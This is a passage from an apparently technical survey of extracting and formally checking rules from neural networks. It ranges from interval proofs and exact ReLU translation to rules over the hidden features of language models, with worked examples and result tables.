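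Some networks don't behave like a finite automaton at all, and neither rule can change that. Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process. Balanced parentheses are one such language, because they can nest to any depth. The eight levels that Weiss and colleagues extracted therefore reflect their time limit as much as the network. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses automata that read trees, which suit nesting better than sequences do.

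## Proving that an extracted rule holds for the network

The fidelity figures so far come from tests on samples of inputs, so a rule with a perfect score can still fail on untested inputs. If a rule fails on 0.3% of inputs, a thousand random tests have about a one in twenty chance of missing every failure. Tests on ordinary inputs are also little evidence of what happens on unusual ones. Weiss and colleagues' email network had a perfect test score but accepted "25.net" as an address.

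Some rules must hold without exception. An operator who relies on the rule "if the second joint is below 90 degrees, the arm will not hit the table" needs it to hold for every position it covers, including the infinitely many that nobody will test. A method that uses only the network's outputs, such as TREPAN, can prove this only if there are few enough inputs to try them all. Otherwise, the proof has to use the network's weights.

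### Validity interval analysis

In 1994, Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described a way to construct such proofs. Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, works even when hidden units have no clear meaning and take values anywhere in their range, which SUBSET cannot handle. It gives each unit an interval, the lowest and highest value its activation may take, and looks for a contradiction in the network as a whole:

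1. Set the input intervals to the rule's conditions. Set the output interval to the values that would break the rule. Give each hidden unit its full range.
2. Go forwards. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest values it can reach given the intervals in the layer before, and tighten its interval accordingly.
3. Go backwards. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest values that are compatible with the intervals in the layer after, and tighten again.
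4. Repeat until some interval is empty or nothing changes any more.

If an interval is empty, no input can meet the rule's conditions and break its conclusion, so the rule always holds. Steps 2 and 3 use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when other weighted sums have limits. Activation functions are not linear, but the usual ones never decrease, so a limit on a unit's activation can be converted into a limit on its weighted sum.

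### A proof by hand

The toy loan network from the beginning is small enough that we can do this on paper. Its units are h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5), and its score is y = 0.5h₁ + h₂. The inputs can now take any value from 0 to 1, where x₁ is how steady the applicant's income is and x₂ is the share of the loan covered by collateral. The lender approves a loan if its score is above 0.9, and the rule to prove is "if collateral covers at least half of the loan, approve".

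Suppose the rule had an exception, an applicant with x₂ ≥ 0.5 and y ≤ 0.9.

- **Forwards:** h₁ must be between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0.5 and 2.5. The score could then be as low as 0.5, so there is no contradiction yet.
- **Backwards to the hidden units:** h₂ contributes at least 0.5 to a score of at most 0.9, which leaves at most 0.4 for 0.5h₁. So h₁ is at most 0.8. In the same way, h₂ is at most 0.9.
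- **Backwards to the inputs:** For h₂ to be at most 0.9 when x₂ is at least 0.5, x₁ has to be at least 0.6. For h₁ to be at most 0.8, x₁ has to be at most 0.65.
- **Forwards again:** h₁ is now at least 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.7, and h₂ is at least −0.65 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.85. The score is at least 0.35 + 0.85 = 1.2.

A score cannot be at least 1.2 and at most 0.9, so the exception does not exist. The first forward pass was too crude to show this. The proof succeeded because assuming an exception exists restricted x₁ to a narrow range, and no applicant in that range has a low score.

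### True rules that the method misses

Each step removes only values that no exception could produce. If a rule had an exception, running that input through the network would give activations within all the limits. No step could remove them, so the intervals would never become empty. The method therefore cannot accept a false rule, rounding errors aside.

A method that looks at one layer of weights at a time can fail to prove a true rule. For example, suppose a network has inputs a and b between 0 and 1, hidden units h₁ = a, h₂ = b and h₃ = 1 − 0.5a − 0.5b, and output y = h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃. The inputs cancel, so the output is always 2, and the rule "the output is above 1.5 for every input" is true.

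To prove it, assume that y is at most 1.5. Working backwards, we find that h₃ can be at most 0.75, since h₁ and h₂ are never negative. That requires a + b to be at least 0.5. But a and b can each still take any value from 0 to 1, so the process stops without narrowing their intervals or emptying any interval. The last layer's limits allow the hidden units to have the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which would give a score of 1.5. No input produces that combination, because when a and b are both 0.5, h₃ is also 0.5. The method misses this because the intervals record the range of each unit separately, without the relationships between units.

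A failed proof is not evidence against a rule. Thrun considered using non-linear optimization to examine several layers at once, which could prove more rules. But the efficient methods for doing that might also accept rules that don't describe the network accurately.

### The robot arm

The method checks proposed rules, so it needs a source of candidates. One option is to start with the broadest possible rule, such as "every position is safe", and split its range whenever the proof fails. Another is to take candidates from a decision tree. In the main experiment, Thrun started with rules that each covered a single example, which are trivial to prove, and widened their intervals a little at a time for as long as the proof succeeded.

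The task was to tell which positions of a robot arm with five joints would make it hit the table it stood on. A network with five hidden units had learned from 8,192 examples to calculate where the tip of the arm would be. For one starting position, widening removed eight of the ten limits on the joint angles and left the rule "if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, the arm is safe". This rule alone covers 17.1% of all positions. Most rules covered far less:

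| Rules extracted | Average share of positions covered by one rule (%) | Share covered by all of them together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 47.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 61.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.335 | 84.4 |

(The paper's text has a rosier figure for the start, over half of the space from 11 rules, which does not fit these numbers.)

The last 9,000 rules added less than 23 points. Each rule describes a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each joint, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. The boxes therefore have to get smaller toward the boundary, and no finite number of them will fill the space completely. Positions close to the table are also where an operator would most want a rule.

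The proofs also show only that a rule holds for the network. If the network's estimate of the arm tip's position is off by a centimetre, an arm following a proved rule can still hit the table.

Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". This is certainly right in some cases if the rules can only join conditions with "and". For example, parity (whether an odd number of inputs are on) takes 128 such rules for eight inputs and over 500 million for 30, although a network with about 30 hidden units can compute the 30-input version. But how compact the rules can be depends on what they are allowed to mention, and a rule that can mention the number of inputs that are on describes parity completely in one line.

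### Exact translation

For networks with ReLU units, there is a way to get a complete set of rules with no proof search at all. A ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum (on) or outputs zero (off). Once we fix which units are on, everything left in the network is a weighted sum, and the network reduces to a single linear formula. Each on-off pattern therefore gives one rule. These are the rules for the toy loan network:

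| h₁ | h₂ | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ − 2x₂ < 0.5 | 2.5x₂ |
| On | Off | 2x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0.5 | x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5 |
| Off | On | 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − 2x₂ < 0.5 | −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| Off | Off | x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0 | 0 |

The table has the same content as the network but makes some facts easier to see. For example, if collateral covers at least half of the loan, only the first and third rows can apply, and the lowest score in either is 1.25. The interval proof showed only that the score was above 0.9.

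The problem is that the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit, reaching 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 for 20 units. Many of these may be impossible, particularly if there are few inputs. With two inputs and a single hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. *REALM* (2026) gives a general upper limit that grows like n^(pL), where n is the number of units in the widest layer, p the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers. For ten inputs and two layers of 20 units, that is 20²⁰, a looser limit than the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) patterns given by doubling. *REALM* concludes that the exact regions can be too fine to interpret and merges them into a few larger ones, which makes the result approximate again.

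In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) tried exact translation on networks with two hidden layers of five units each. Their method builds a tree that tests whether each unit is on, one unit at a time. The method then deletes every path whose conditions contradict each other. They compared the result with C5 decision trees that imitate the network. The exact rules have 100% fidelity by construction.

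| Task | C5 tree: fidelity (%) | C5 tree: rules | C5 tree: conditions per rule | Exact: rules | Exact: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside or outside a circle | 97.5 | 39 | 1.9 | 13 | 11 |
| Skin or not, from colour | 91.9 | 48 | 2.6 | 29 | 11 |
| Occupancy | 99.95 | 3 | 1.2 | 14 | 11 |
| HIGGS (physics) | 84.9 | 86 | 6.7 | 110 | 11 |
| Simulated sheepdog, driving | 92.7 | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9 |

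On 16 of the 20 tasks that Nguyen and colleagues tried, the exact translation needed more rules than the C5 tree. On the other four, including three in the table, it needed fewer, because its conditions can cut through the input space at any angle, while the tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. The exact rules are hard to read because of their conditions. In tasks with two classes, each rule has 11, one for each hidden unit and one for the output, and each can involve all the inputs. One C5 rule identifies a patch of an image as skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value at most 157 and its red value above 231. The corresponding exact rule has 11 inequalities, the first of which is −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23. This is what the first hidden unit computes, so it is as hard to read in the rule as it was in the network.

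Newer work has made the translation faster and more general, but this problem remains. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extend it to convolutional and recurrent networks. They concede that the trees may be too complex to understand and that the method may still not work for image tasks. They use the trees to calculate how much each input matters to the network. LIME and SHAP, popular tools that estimate this without looking inside the network, gave different results, and in test cases with a known answer only the tree calculation was right. An exact translation can therefore serve as a reference for checking other explanations, even if nobody reads it.

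A network can also be translated into Łukasiewicz logic, where statements have degrees of truth from 0 to 1. In this logic, "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1), "a or b" is min(1, a + b), and "not a" is 1 − a. A ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1 therefore computes "and" exactly. Every ReLU network with whole-number weights and constants corresponds to a formula in this logic, as long as its inputs and output stay between 0 and 1 and it meets a mild technical condition. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) prove that two of these networks compute the same function if and only if a fixed list of axioms can turn one formula into the other. With additional axioms, the result also covers fractional and real weights.

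The formula keeps the network's layers, so a large network gives a large formula. But networks that look different can compute the same function. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, both max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) and max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) equal x. If a network has a short, readable equivalent in this logic, the theorem guarantees that some finite series of rewriting steps leads to it, but not that those steps are easy to find.

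### How hard it is to check a rule

Interval analysis is sometimes inconclusive, and listing every on-off pattern can take impractically long. There is almost certainly no method that is always both fast and correct, because Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking rules on ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has short evidence that a computer can verify quickly. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

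A counterexample shows that a rule does not hold for the network. Wurm describes a counterexample by which units are on or off and which of the rule's conditions it meets. Once these are fixed, the remaining requirements are linear, so linear programming can quickly determine whether any input satisfies them. The problem is hard because there may be exponentially many patterns to try.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in the class, Wurm turns a famous logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let f(z) be z cut off at 0 and 1, which a few ReLU units can compute. The network then looks like this:

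1. Each variable has an input x between 0 and 1. One unit computes f(2x − 1) and stands for "true", and another computes f(1 − 2x) and stands for "false". An input of 1 turns on only the first and an input of 0 only the second. At 0.5 both are zero.
2. Each clause has a unit that adds up the three units it mentions and applies f. For "A or B or not C", these are the "true" units of A and B and the "false" unit of C.
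3. With q clauses, the output is max(0, sum of the clause units − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". Any solution to the 3SAT puzzle breaks the rule, because entering it as zeros and ones gives an output of 1. Conversely, if some input gives an output of 1, each clause contains at least one unit above zero, and rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 gives a solution. So the rule holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast rule checker could therefore solve 3SAT quickly, which hardly any computer scientist believes is possible.

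The rule in this argument is about as simple as a rule can be, so restricting ourselves to simple rules doesn't avoid the difficulty. Wurm shows that the difficulty is the same for oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums, and for M-of-N rules. It is also the same for monotonicity rules, such as "a higher income never lowers the score", which one can check by comparing the outputs of two copies of the network.

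The proof uses a network built only to encode a puzzle, so a typical rule on a typical trained network may be easier to check. A rule's conditions may fix the state of most units, which leaves few patterns to examine. In the collateral example, h₂ is on for every applicant the rule covers. Even when the conditions fix no units, a network with ten hidden units has at most 1,024 patterns. Still, the proof implies that, as networks grow, any method has to be slow on some of them or leave some rules undecided, as interval analysis does.

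Another of Wurm's theorems is relevant to Thrun's doubt. If only one function that a ReLU network can compute obeys a given finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules, that function is constant. The conclusions of these rules limit the output without referring to the input, as in "the score is between 1 and 2". Wherever the score varies with the input, one can therefore shift the score slightly and still obey every rule. The theorem concerns exact scores, not decisions such as "approve". The exact translation avoids this limitation by including the inputs in its conclusions, as in "the score is 2.5x₂".

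Thrun attempted to verify extracted rules three decades before Wurm, who knew of no earlier attempt. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that has also done this, in various forms, since 2019. The tool fits a decision tree to the activations of a hidden layer, takes rules from the tree, and passes them to Marabou, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that there is none. One of the paper's rules for handwritten digits shows why this check is needed. The rule combines 15 on-off conditions and is meant to pick out images that the network correctly classifies as a 2. It held for all 917 training images that met the conditions, but for only 94.7% of new ones.

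A proof from Prophecy may cover fewer inputs than the rule does, so a claim that it has proved a rule is incomplete without the region covered. The tool first looks for counterexamples only within the range of values found in the training examples that support the rule. If it finds one or runs out of time, it fixes the hidden layer to the values of a single example and, if necessary, fixes the input as well. Once the input is fixed, the proof is bound to succeed, but it covers only one image.

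Finding rules, like checking them, is hard. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, cites a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Learning rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so training a network first does not avoid the difficulty.

### Rules from minimal reasons

Proofs can also start from a single decision. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be left out. Take the loan unit that approves when a − b + c − 0.5 is above zero, and an applicant with an income (a = 1), no debts (b = 0) and a home (c = 1). To find an explanation, start with all three facts and try to drop each in turn:

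- Without the income, the worst case is a = 0, and the sum is still 0.5. Drop it.
- Without "no debts" as well, the worst case is 0 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. Keep it.
- Without the home, the worst case is 0 − 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Keep it.

The explanation is "no debts and a home", a rule also proved to hold for every other applicant. Trying the facts in a different order could have given "an income and no debts" instead. Thrun found his rule for the robot arm in much the same way, by removing limits from one position as long as the proof held.

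The worst case is easy to find here because the score is a weighted sum and each input can be set separately to its least favourable value. With hidden ReLU units, every attempt to drop a fact is a rule check of the kind that Wurm proved hard.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) therefore uses simple graph convolutions (SGCs), networks that classify linked items and have no activation functions between their layers. On Cora, a collection of 2,708 research papers, an SGC assigns each paper to one of seven subjects from the words in that paper and in papers up to two citations away. Each subject's score is a weighted sum of the words present, so finding an explanation takes only a single pass through them.

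The explanations are guaranteed to hold when any words outside them are removed, but not when new words are added. This guarantee is narrower than the definition suggests. The explanations are also long, with a median of 32 word occurrences on Cora and a maximum of 2,426.

To get general rules, Cavalcante and Rocha replaced particular papers with distances, as in "this word is in the explanation, from a paper one citation away", and fitted a decision tree to the network's answers. They compared their rules with those of an earlier method, LogicXGNN, using trees of the same maximum depth:

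| Papers | New method: fidelity (%) | New method: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity (%) | LogicXGNN: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7 | 77 | 78.6 | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5 | 72 | 76.6 | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9 | 31 | 69.7 | 153 |

These rules are no longer guaranteed to hold for the network, as Cavalcante and Rocha point out. Each explanation is proved for the paper it explains, but the tree that generalizes from these explanations only approximates the network. On Cora, the two disagree about nearly one paper in ten.

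The conditions of the rules also depend on the answer they are supposed to predict. An explanation consists of words that support the subject the network chose, and the procedure always drops a word that favours every other subject over that one. The remaining words are therefore a strong hint about the network's choice, which may account for part of the high fidelity. This dependence also means that the rules can't be applied to a new paper without first running the network on it.

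## Rules over the hidden features of deep networks

An exact translation of a network has conditions as hard to read as the hidden units they come from, and DeepRED produces many more rules when it removes those units. Another option is to keep the hidden layers and look for short rules that describe when each unit turns on, given the layer before it. Whether such rules exist depends on the layer and on whether their conditions can refer to single units, groups of similar units, or directions that run across many units.

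### Trading error for length

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for the best M-of-N rule for one hidden unit at a time. Unlike the older MofN algorithm, their method doesn't need weights that fall into clusters:

1. It chooses a cut-off for the unit's activation. The best cut-off is the one with the highest information gain, which means that knowing whether the unit is above it reduces the uncertainty about the network's final answer the most.
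2. It chooses a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, except that these should say as much as possible about whether the unit is on. An input can therefore have different cut-offs in the rules for different units.
3. If an input has a negative weight, its condition becomes "not above the cut-off".
4. It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights, largest first.
5. It tries every M-of-N rule that uses the first N inputs on this list, for every N, and keeps the rule with the lowest loss.

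With 25 inputs this means trying about 325 rules, whereas there are over 33 million sets of inputs that a rule could mention.

The loss is E + βC, where E is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, C measures the rule's length when written as a list of plain conjunctions, and β sets how much error is worth accepting for a shorter rule. An M-of-N rule expands into one conjunction of M conditions for each way of choosing M conditions from N. C is the logarithm of the total number of conditions in these conjunctions, divided by the logarithm of the highest total possible with the same number of inputs.

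Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate this with a unit in the first layer of a network that recognises small grey pictures of clothing. The unit sees a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, so it has 25 inputs. As they raised β, the method returned three different rules:

| Rule | Conditions when written out | C | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 5 × 1,287 = 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| 3-of-4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.14 | 4.3 |
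| 1-of-1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 13 |

(The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they appear to be fractions. It also gives an error of 0.013% for final-layer rules whose accuracy is 98.7% in its own table.)

Replacing the 5-of-13 rule with the 3-of-4 rule raises the error by 0.018 and lowers the complexity by 0.35, so the shorter rule is better once β is above about 0.05. The single condition is best only if β is above about 0.6. The 3-of-4 rule seems like a good choice for most purposes.

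It explains very little about the network, though. This unit had the highest information gain of the 784 positions where the network applies the same filter, but the gain was only 0.015, less than 1% of the uncertainty about which of the ten kinds of clothing the network will choose.

### Which layers have short rules

The main experiment used networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each had two convolutional layers, a linear layer of 128 units and a final layer with one output per digit. Odense and d'Avila Garcez took the inputs for each layer from the network itself, so errors in one layer's rules could not affect the next layer's.

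Only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate, where accuracy means agreement with the network's unit. The same was true on two more datasets, one of faces and one of clothing.

| Data | C with β = 0 | C with β = 0.1 | Accuracy with β = 0 (%) | Accuracy with β = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0.06 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 0.06 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Faces | 0.03 | 0.024 | 100 | 99.9 |

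Because C is a logarithm, the difference on MNIST is much larger than it looks. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to roughly 10²⁷ conditions, and 0.06 to about 220, which is between a 3-of-8 rule and a 4-of-8 rule. Giving up 0.9 points of accuracy therefore turned an unreadable rule into a short one. The accuracies are less impressive than they seem, because each output is on for only one digit, so a rule that never fires would agree with it about 90% of the time.

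The 128-unit linear layer was much harder to describe than the two layers before it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many of its inputs hardly matter individually but matter a lot together. Suppose a unit has three inputs with a weight of 1 and 300 with a weight of 0.05. The three can add at most 3 to the sum, while the 300 can add up to 15. An M-of-N rule can't represent the 300 well because it either leaves an input out or counts it as much as any other.

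This explanation fits another of their results. In a second network, the convolutional layers used tanh instead of ReLU. The linear layer's design was unchanged, but simpler rules could describe it with little increase in error. Tanh flattens out at both ends, which may leave fewer inputs of marginal relevance. But the 128-unit layer never had an activation function, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having many inputs from the effect of being linear.

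The third network was an exception. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained its first three layers as an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input, and then trained the final layer separately. The linear layer had fairly simple rules, and their error rose much only when complexity fell below 0.08. But the final layer had no accurate rules of any length, although the paper's abstract contradicts this result by counting autoencoders among the successes for that layer. One possible reason is that reproducing an image doesn't require the earlier layers to separate the digits, so the final layer has to combine many units to do it. If so, the autoencoder moved the difficulty to a different layer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave the question open.

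Their search may also miss better rules. Sorting by weight is sure to give the best M-of-N rule only if the inputs can vary independently. Suppose A and B have the largest weights, exactly one of them is always on, and the unit is on whenever a third input, C, is. The best rule is "if C". The search never tries C without A and B, so it returns "2 of {A, B, C}", which is equally accurate but has six conditions when written out, instead of one.

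On small networks, the method's rules were at most about three points less accurate than equally complex ones from CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rule lists. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units, so nobody knows how far from optimal the rules for the larger networks are. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tentatively conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic, but may be useful for some of its layers.

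### Giving the units names

A short rule about the final layer still refers to units by number. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) gives them names. It replaces everything after the last convolutional layer of an ordinary image network with rules. Each filter in that layer produces a map of where in the image it responded. NeSyFOLD reduces the map to one number, its overall strength, and counts the filter as "on" if that number exceeds 0.6 times the filter's average strength plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. For a filter with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is 1.9.

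FOLD-SE-M, a rule learner, then takes as input a table of which filters are on for each image. It learns general rules first and then their exceptions, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins". One rule might be "the image belongs to class 2 if filter 54 is on, filter 3 is off and exception 1 does not apply".

To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the images that activate it most and checks which labelled objects lie in the areas where it responds. The name can include every object that scores close to the top one, so if cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the filter becomes "cabinets/door". The rule above might then read "the image shows a bathroom if there is a bathtub, there is no bed and exception 1 does not apply". But the names come from a filter's strongest responses, while the rule applies to every image above the cut-off, so a weaker response to another white, curved object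 would also count as a bathtub.

In tests, Padalkar and colleagues' rule sets were smaller and more faithful than those from an earlier system, ERIC. Fidelity and accuracy generally fell as they added classes. They explain that the filters then have to represent more classes, so reducing each filter to on or off loses more information. Even the original network was right only about 70% of the time on ten kinds of room. Training the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class made the rule sets smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity.

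Rules can also refer to groups of filters. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups filters that produce similar feature maps and extracts rules from the groups. Grouping suits a redundant code, in which several filters represent the same concept. It can't separate two concepts that share a filter, because every group containing that filter represents both.

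Vision transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks, have no such filters. They cut an image into patches, let every patch exchange information with every other, and collect the result in one summary vector. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, train a new linear layer on this vector, with an S-shaped function that keeps each unit between 0 and 1. Three penalties shape the layer:

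- A contrastive penalty pulls together the codes of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes.
- An entropy penalty pushes each unit towards 0 or 1. A unit at 0.5 costs 0.69 and one at 0.95 costs 0.20.
- A penalty on the size of the activations keeps most units off.

After training, the method rounds the units' values and passes them to FOLD-SE-M, whose rules determine the final decision. Padalkar and Gupta report that the resulting system is on average 5.14% more accurate than the ordinary vision transformer, whereas earlier systems of this kind often lost accuracy.

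The contrastive penalty makes the rules easy to learn, perhaps too easy, because it encourages units to respond to only one class. If unit 12 is on only for kitchens, "if unit 12, then kitchen" is a perfect rule, but the earlier layers have already recognised the kitchen in a way that nobody can read.

### From hidden units to words

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to any layer of an existing network, without retraining it. For each unit and class, it looks for the cut-off with the highest purity, which is the share of the class above the cut-off plus the share of everything else at or below it. A unit that is above its cut-off for 90% of sad tweets and 20% of other tweets has a purity of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Purity ranges from about 1 for a useless unit to 2 for a perfect one. The best units for each class become the conditions, which a decision tree combines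 into rules.

On four of the small tasks from the ECLAIRE comparison, this gave fidelities of 90.3–92.7% with about 4 to 11 rules, while ECLAIRE reached 87.4–94.7% with 30 to 392. The figures for rule length are less reliable. ECLAIRE's rules for the exclusive-or task are reported to have 263 conditions on average, although the task has only ten inputs. That number is probably the total for all 87 rules, which would be about three conditions per rule.

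Geng and colleagues also tried NEUROLOGIC on DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and 66 million parameters, here trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They extracted a separate rule set from each layer. The rules from layer 1 classified 39% of tweets correctly, those from layer 4 67%, and those from layer 6 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the model itself.

As with Trieu and Son's rules, similar accuracies don't establish fidelity, and here the rules and the model could disagree on as many as 39% of the tweets. The last layer unsurprisingly gives the best rules, because by then the model has almost finished sorting the tweets, much as the digit networks had by their final layer.

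Geng and colleagues translated the conditions into words by masking individual words in a tweet and checking whether a condition switched from true to false. For sadness, the conditions in layer 1 depended mostly on words like "the" and "of" in particular positions, and those in layer 6 on "sad", "lost" and "depression". The translated rules had an F1 score of 0.499 for sadness, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. This is still weak compared with the same rules before translation, so the translation evidently lost much of what the hidden units detect.

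### Directions instead of units

All these methods give each condition one unit or a group of units, which fails if a network stores more concepts than it has units (superposition). Suppose a layer with two units stores three concepts:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 has the same value for B and C, so neither concept has its own unit, though each has its own direction. We can measure how far the activations point in B's direction by multiplying unit 1 by −0.5 and unit 2 by 0.87, adding the results, and replacing a negative sum with zero. This gives 1 when only B is present and 0 when only A or only C is present.

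A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, usually called features, then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, one for each feature. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once. In the small example, three features are enough to rebuild all three rows exactly.

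The method relies on few concepts being present at once. If A and B are both present, the units are at 0.5 and 0.87, and the features for A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts are present, they cancel out and every feature is 0. The training objective also isn't defined in terms of concepts, so a learned feature may correspond to part of a concept or to a mixture of several.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write rules over such features for GPT-2 small, an early language model, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They study its attention heads, which move information between words. For each token, a head calculates a weighted average of information from that token and the earlier ones. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head and used existing ones for the inputs. They calculate two scores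 from the head's learned weights to connect input features to an output feature. The first measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier token, and the second measures how much that earlier feature then raises or lowers the output feature.

These scores give three kinds of rule. In a skip-gram rule, an earlier feature followed by a later one turns the output on. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" predicts "English". In an absence rule, another feature prevents this, as "Montreal" might. A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. For instance, one feature in the first layer tends to respond more strongly when the word "games" appears several times.

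Absence rules arise because attention is limited. One feature responds to "com" after "://", so it seems to detect the ends of web addresses, but "twitter" in the text suppresses it. Suppose "://" has an attention score of 2, "twitter" a score of 3, and eight other tokens a score of 0. The weights are proportional to e raised to the score. Without "twitter", "://" gets 7.4 / 15.4 = 48% of the attention. Adding "twitter", which gets 57%, reduces the share for "://" to 21%. If "://" adds 1 to the output per unit of attention and "twitter" subtracts 0.5, the output falls from 0.48 to −0.07, which the feature's ReLU turns into 0.

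Someone who looks only at texts that activate the feature would miss this rule, since "twitter" doesn't appear in them. Friedman and colleagues found potential distractors like this for many features, though they variously give the share as over a quarter, over a third and a majority. To check that the distractors matter, they took texts that activate a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of the distracting word at the start. On average, the activation fell further with each copy.

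They tested the skip-gram rules on 100 features from each head and found that about 100 pairs of input features described most output features well. The test was fairly easy because it compared texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all, and left out those in between. In later layers, the rules were less accurate and needed more pairs. Even 100 pairs per feature is a lot to read, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and the sampled features alone would take about 1.4 million pairs.

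The rules' conditions can be read directly only in the first layer, where every input corresponds to a token. In later layers, they refer to features that themselves need explaining. Friedman and colleagues also doubt that features from existing autoencoders are the best unit for such rules, and suggest learning the input and output features together in a way that favours short rules.

### Sixteen variables for a whole classifier

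Describing every head of a language model may be more than anyone needs. If the model has been fine-tuned for a single yes-or-no decision, one can ask for rules about that decision only. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, did this for classifiers built on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. (This is a different Gao from the one who worked on weight-sparse transformers.)

The conditions in J-Miner's rules are also directions, but each is named after a word in the model's vocabulary. J-Miner estimates how the hidden activations at each token, in each of the later layers, would affect the final layer. It then uses the model's output weights to turn this estimate into a score for each word in the vocabulary. A variable such as "bad" is on if "bad" is among the three highest-scoring words at any point in the message. J-Miner excludes the class names and similar words so that the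 rules can't simply repeat the answer.

It then ranks the variables by the difference in how often they are on in the two classes. If "click" were on for 70% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and 5% of the others, the gap would be 0.65. The best rule using that variable alone would match the classifier on 0.5 + 0.65/2 = 82.5% of messages, with both classes counting equally. Finally, J-Miner fits either a weighted sum of the top variables or a logical formula with at most five conditions. The table compares the fidelity of these rules on new texts with that of a weighted sum of 16 words that literally occur in the text.

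| Task | 1 variable (%) | 16 variables (%) | 32 variables (%) | Formula, up to 5 conditions (%) | 16 literal words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 92.3 |
| Formal style | 83.3 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 78.7 |
| Toxic comments | 77.8 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 61.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 76.0 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
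| Sarcastic headlines | 58.3 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 66.3 |

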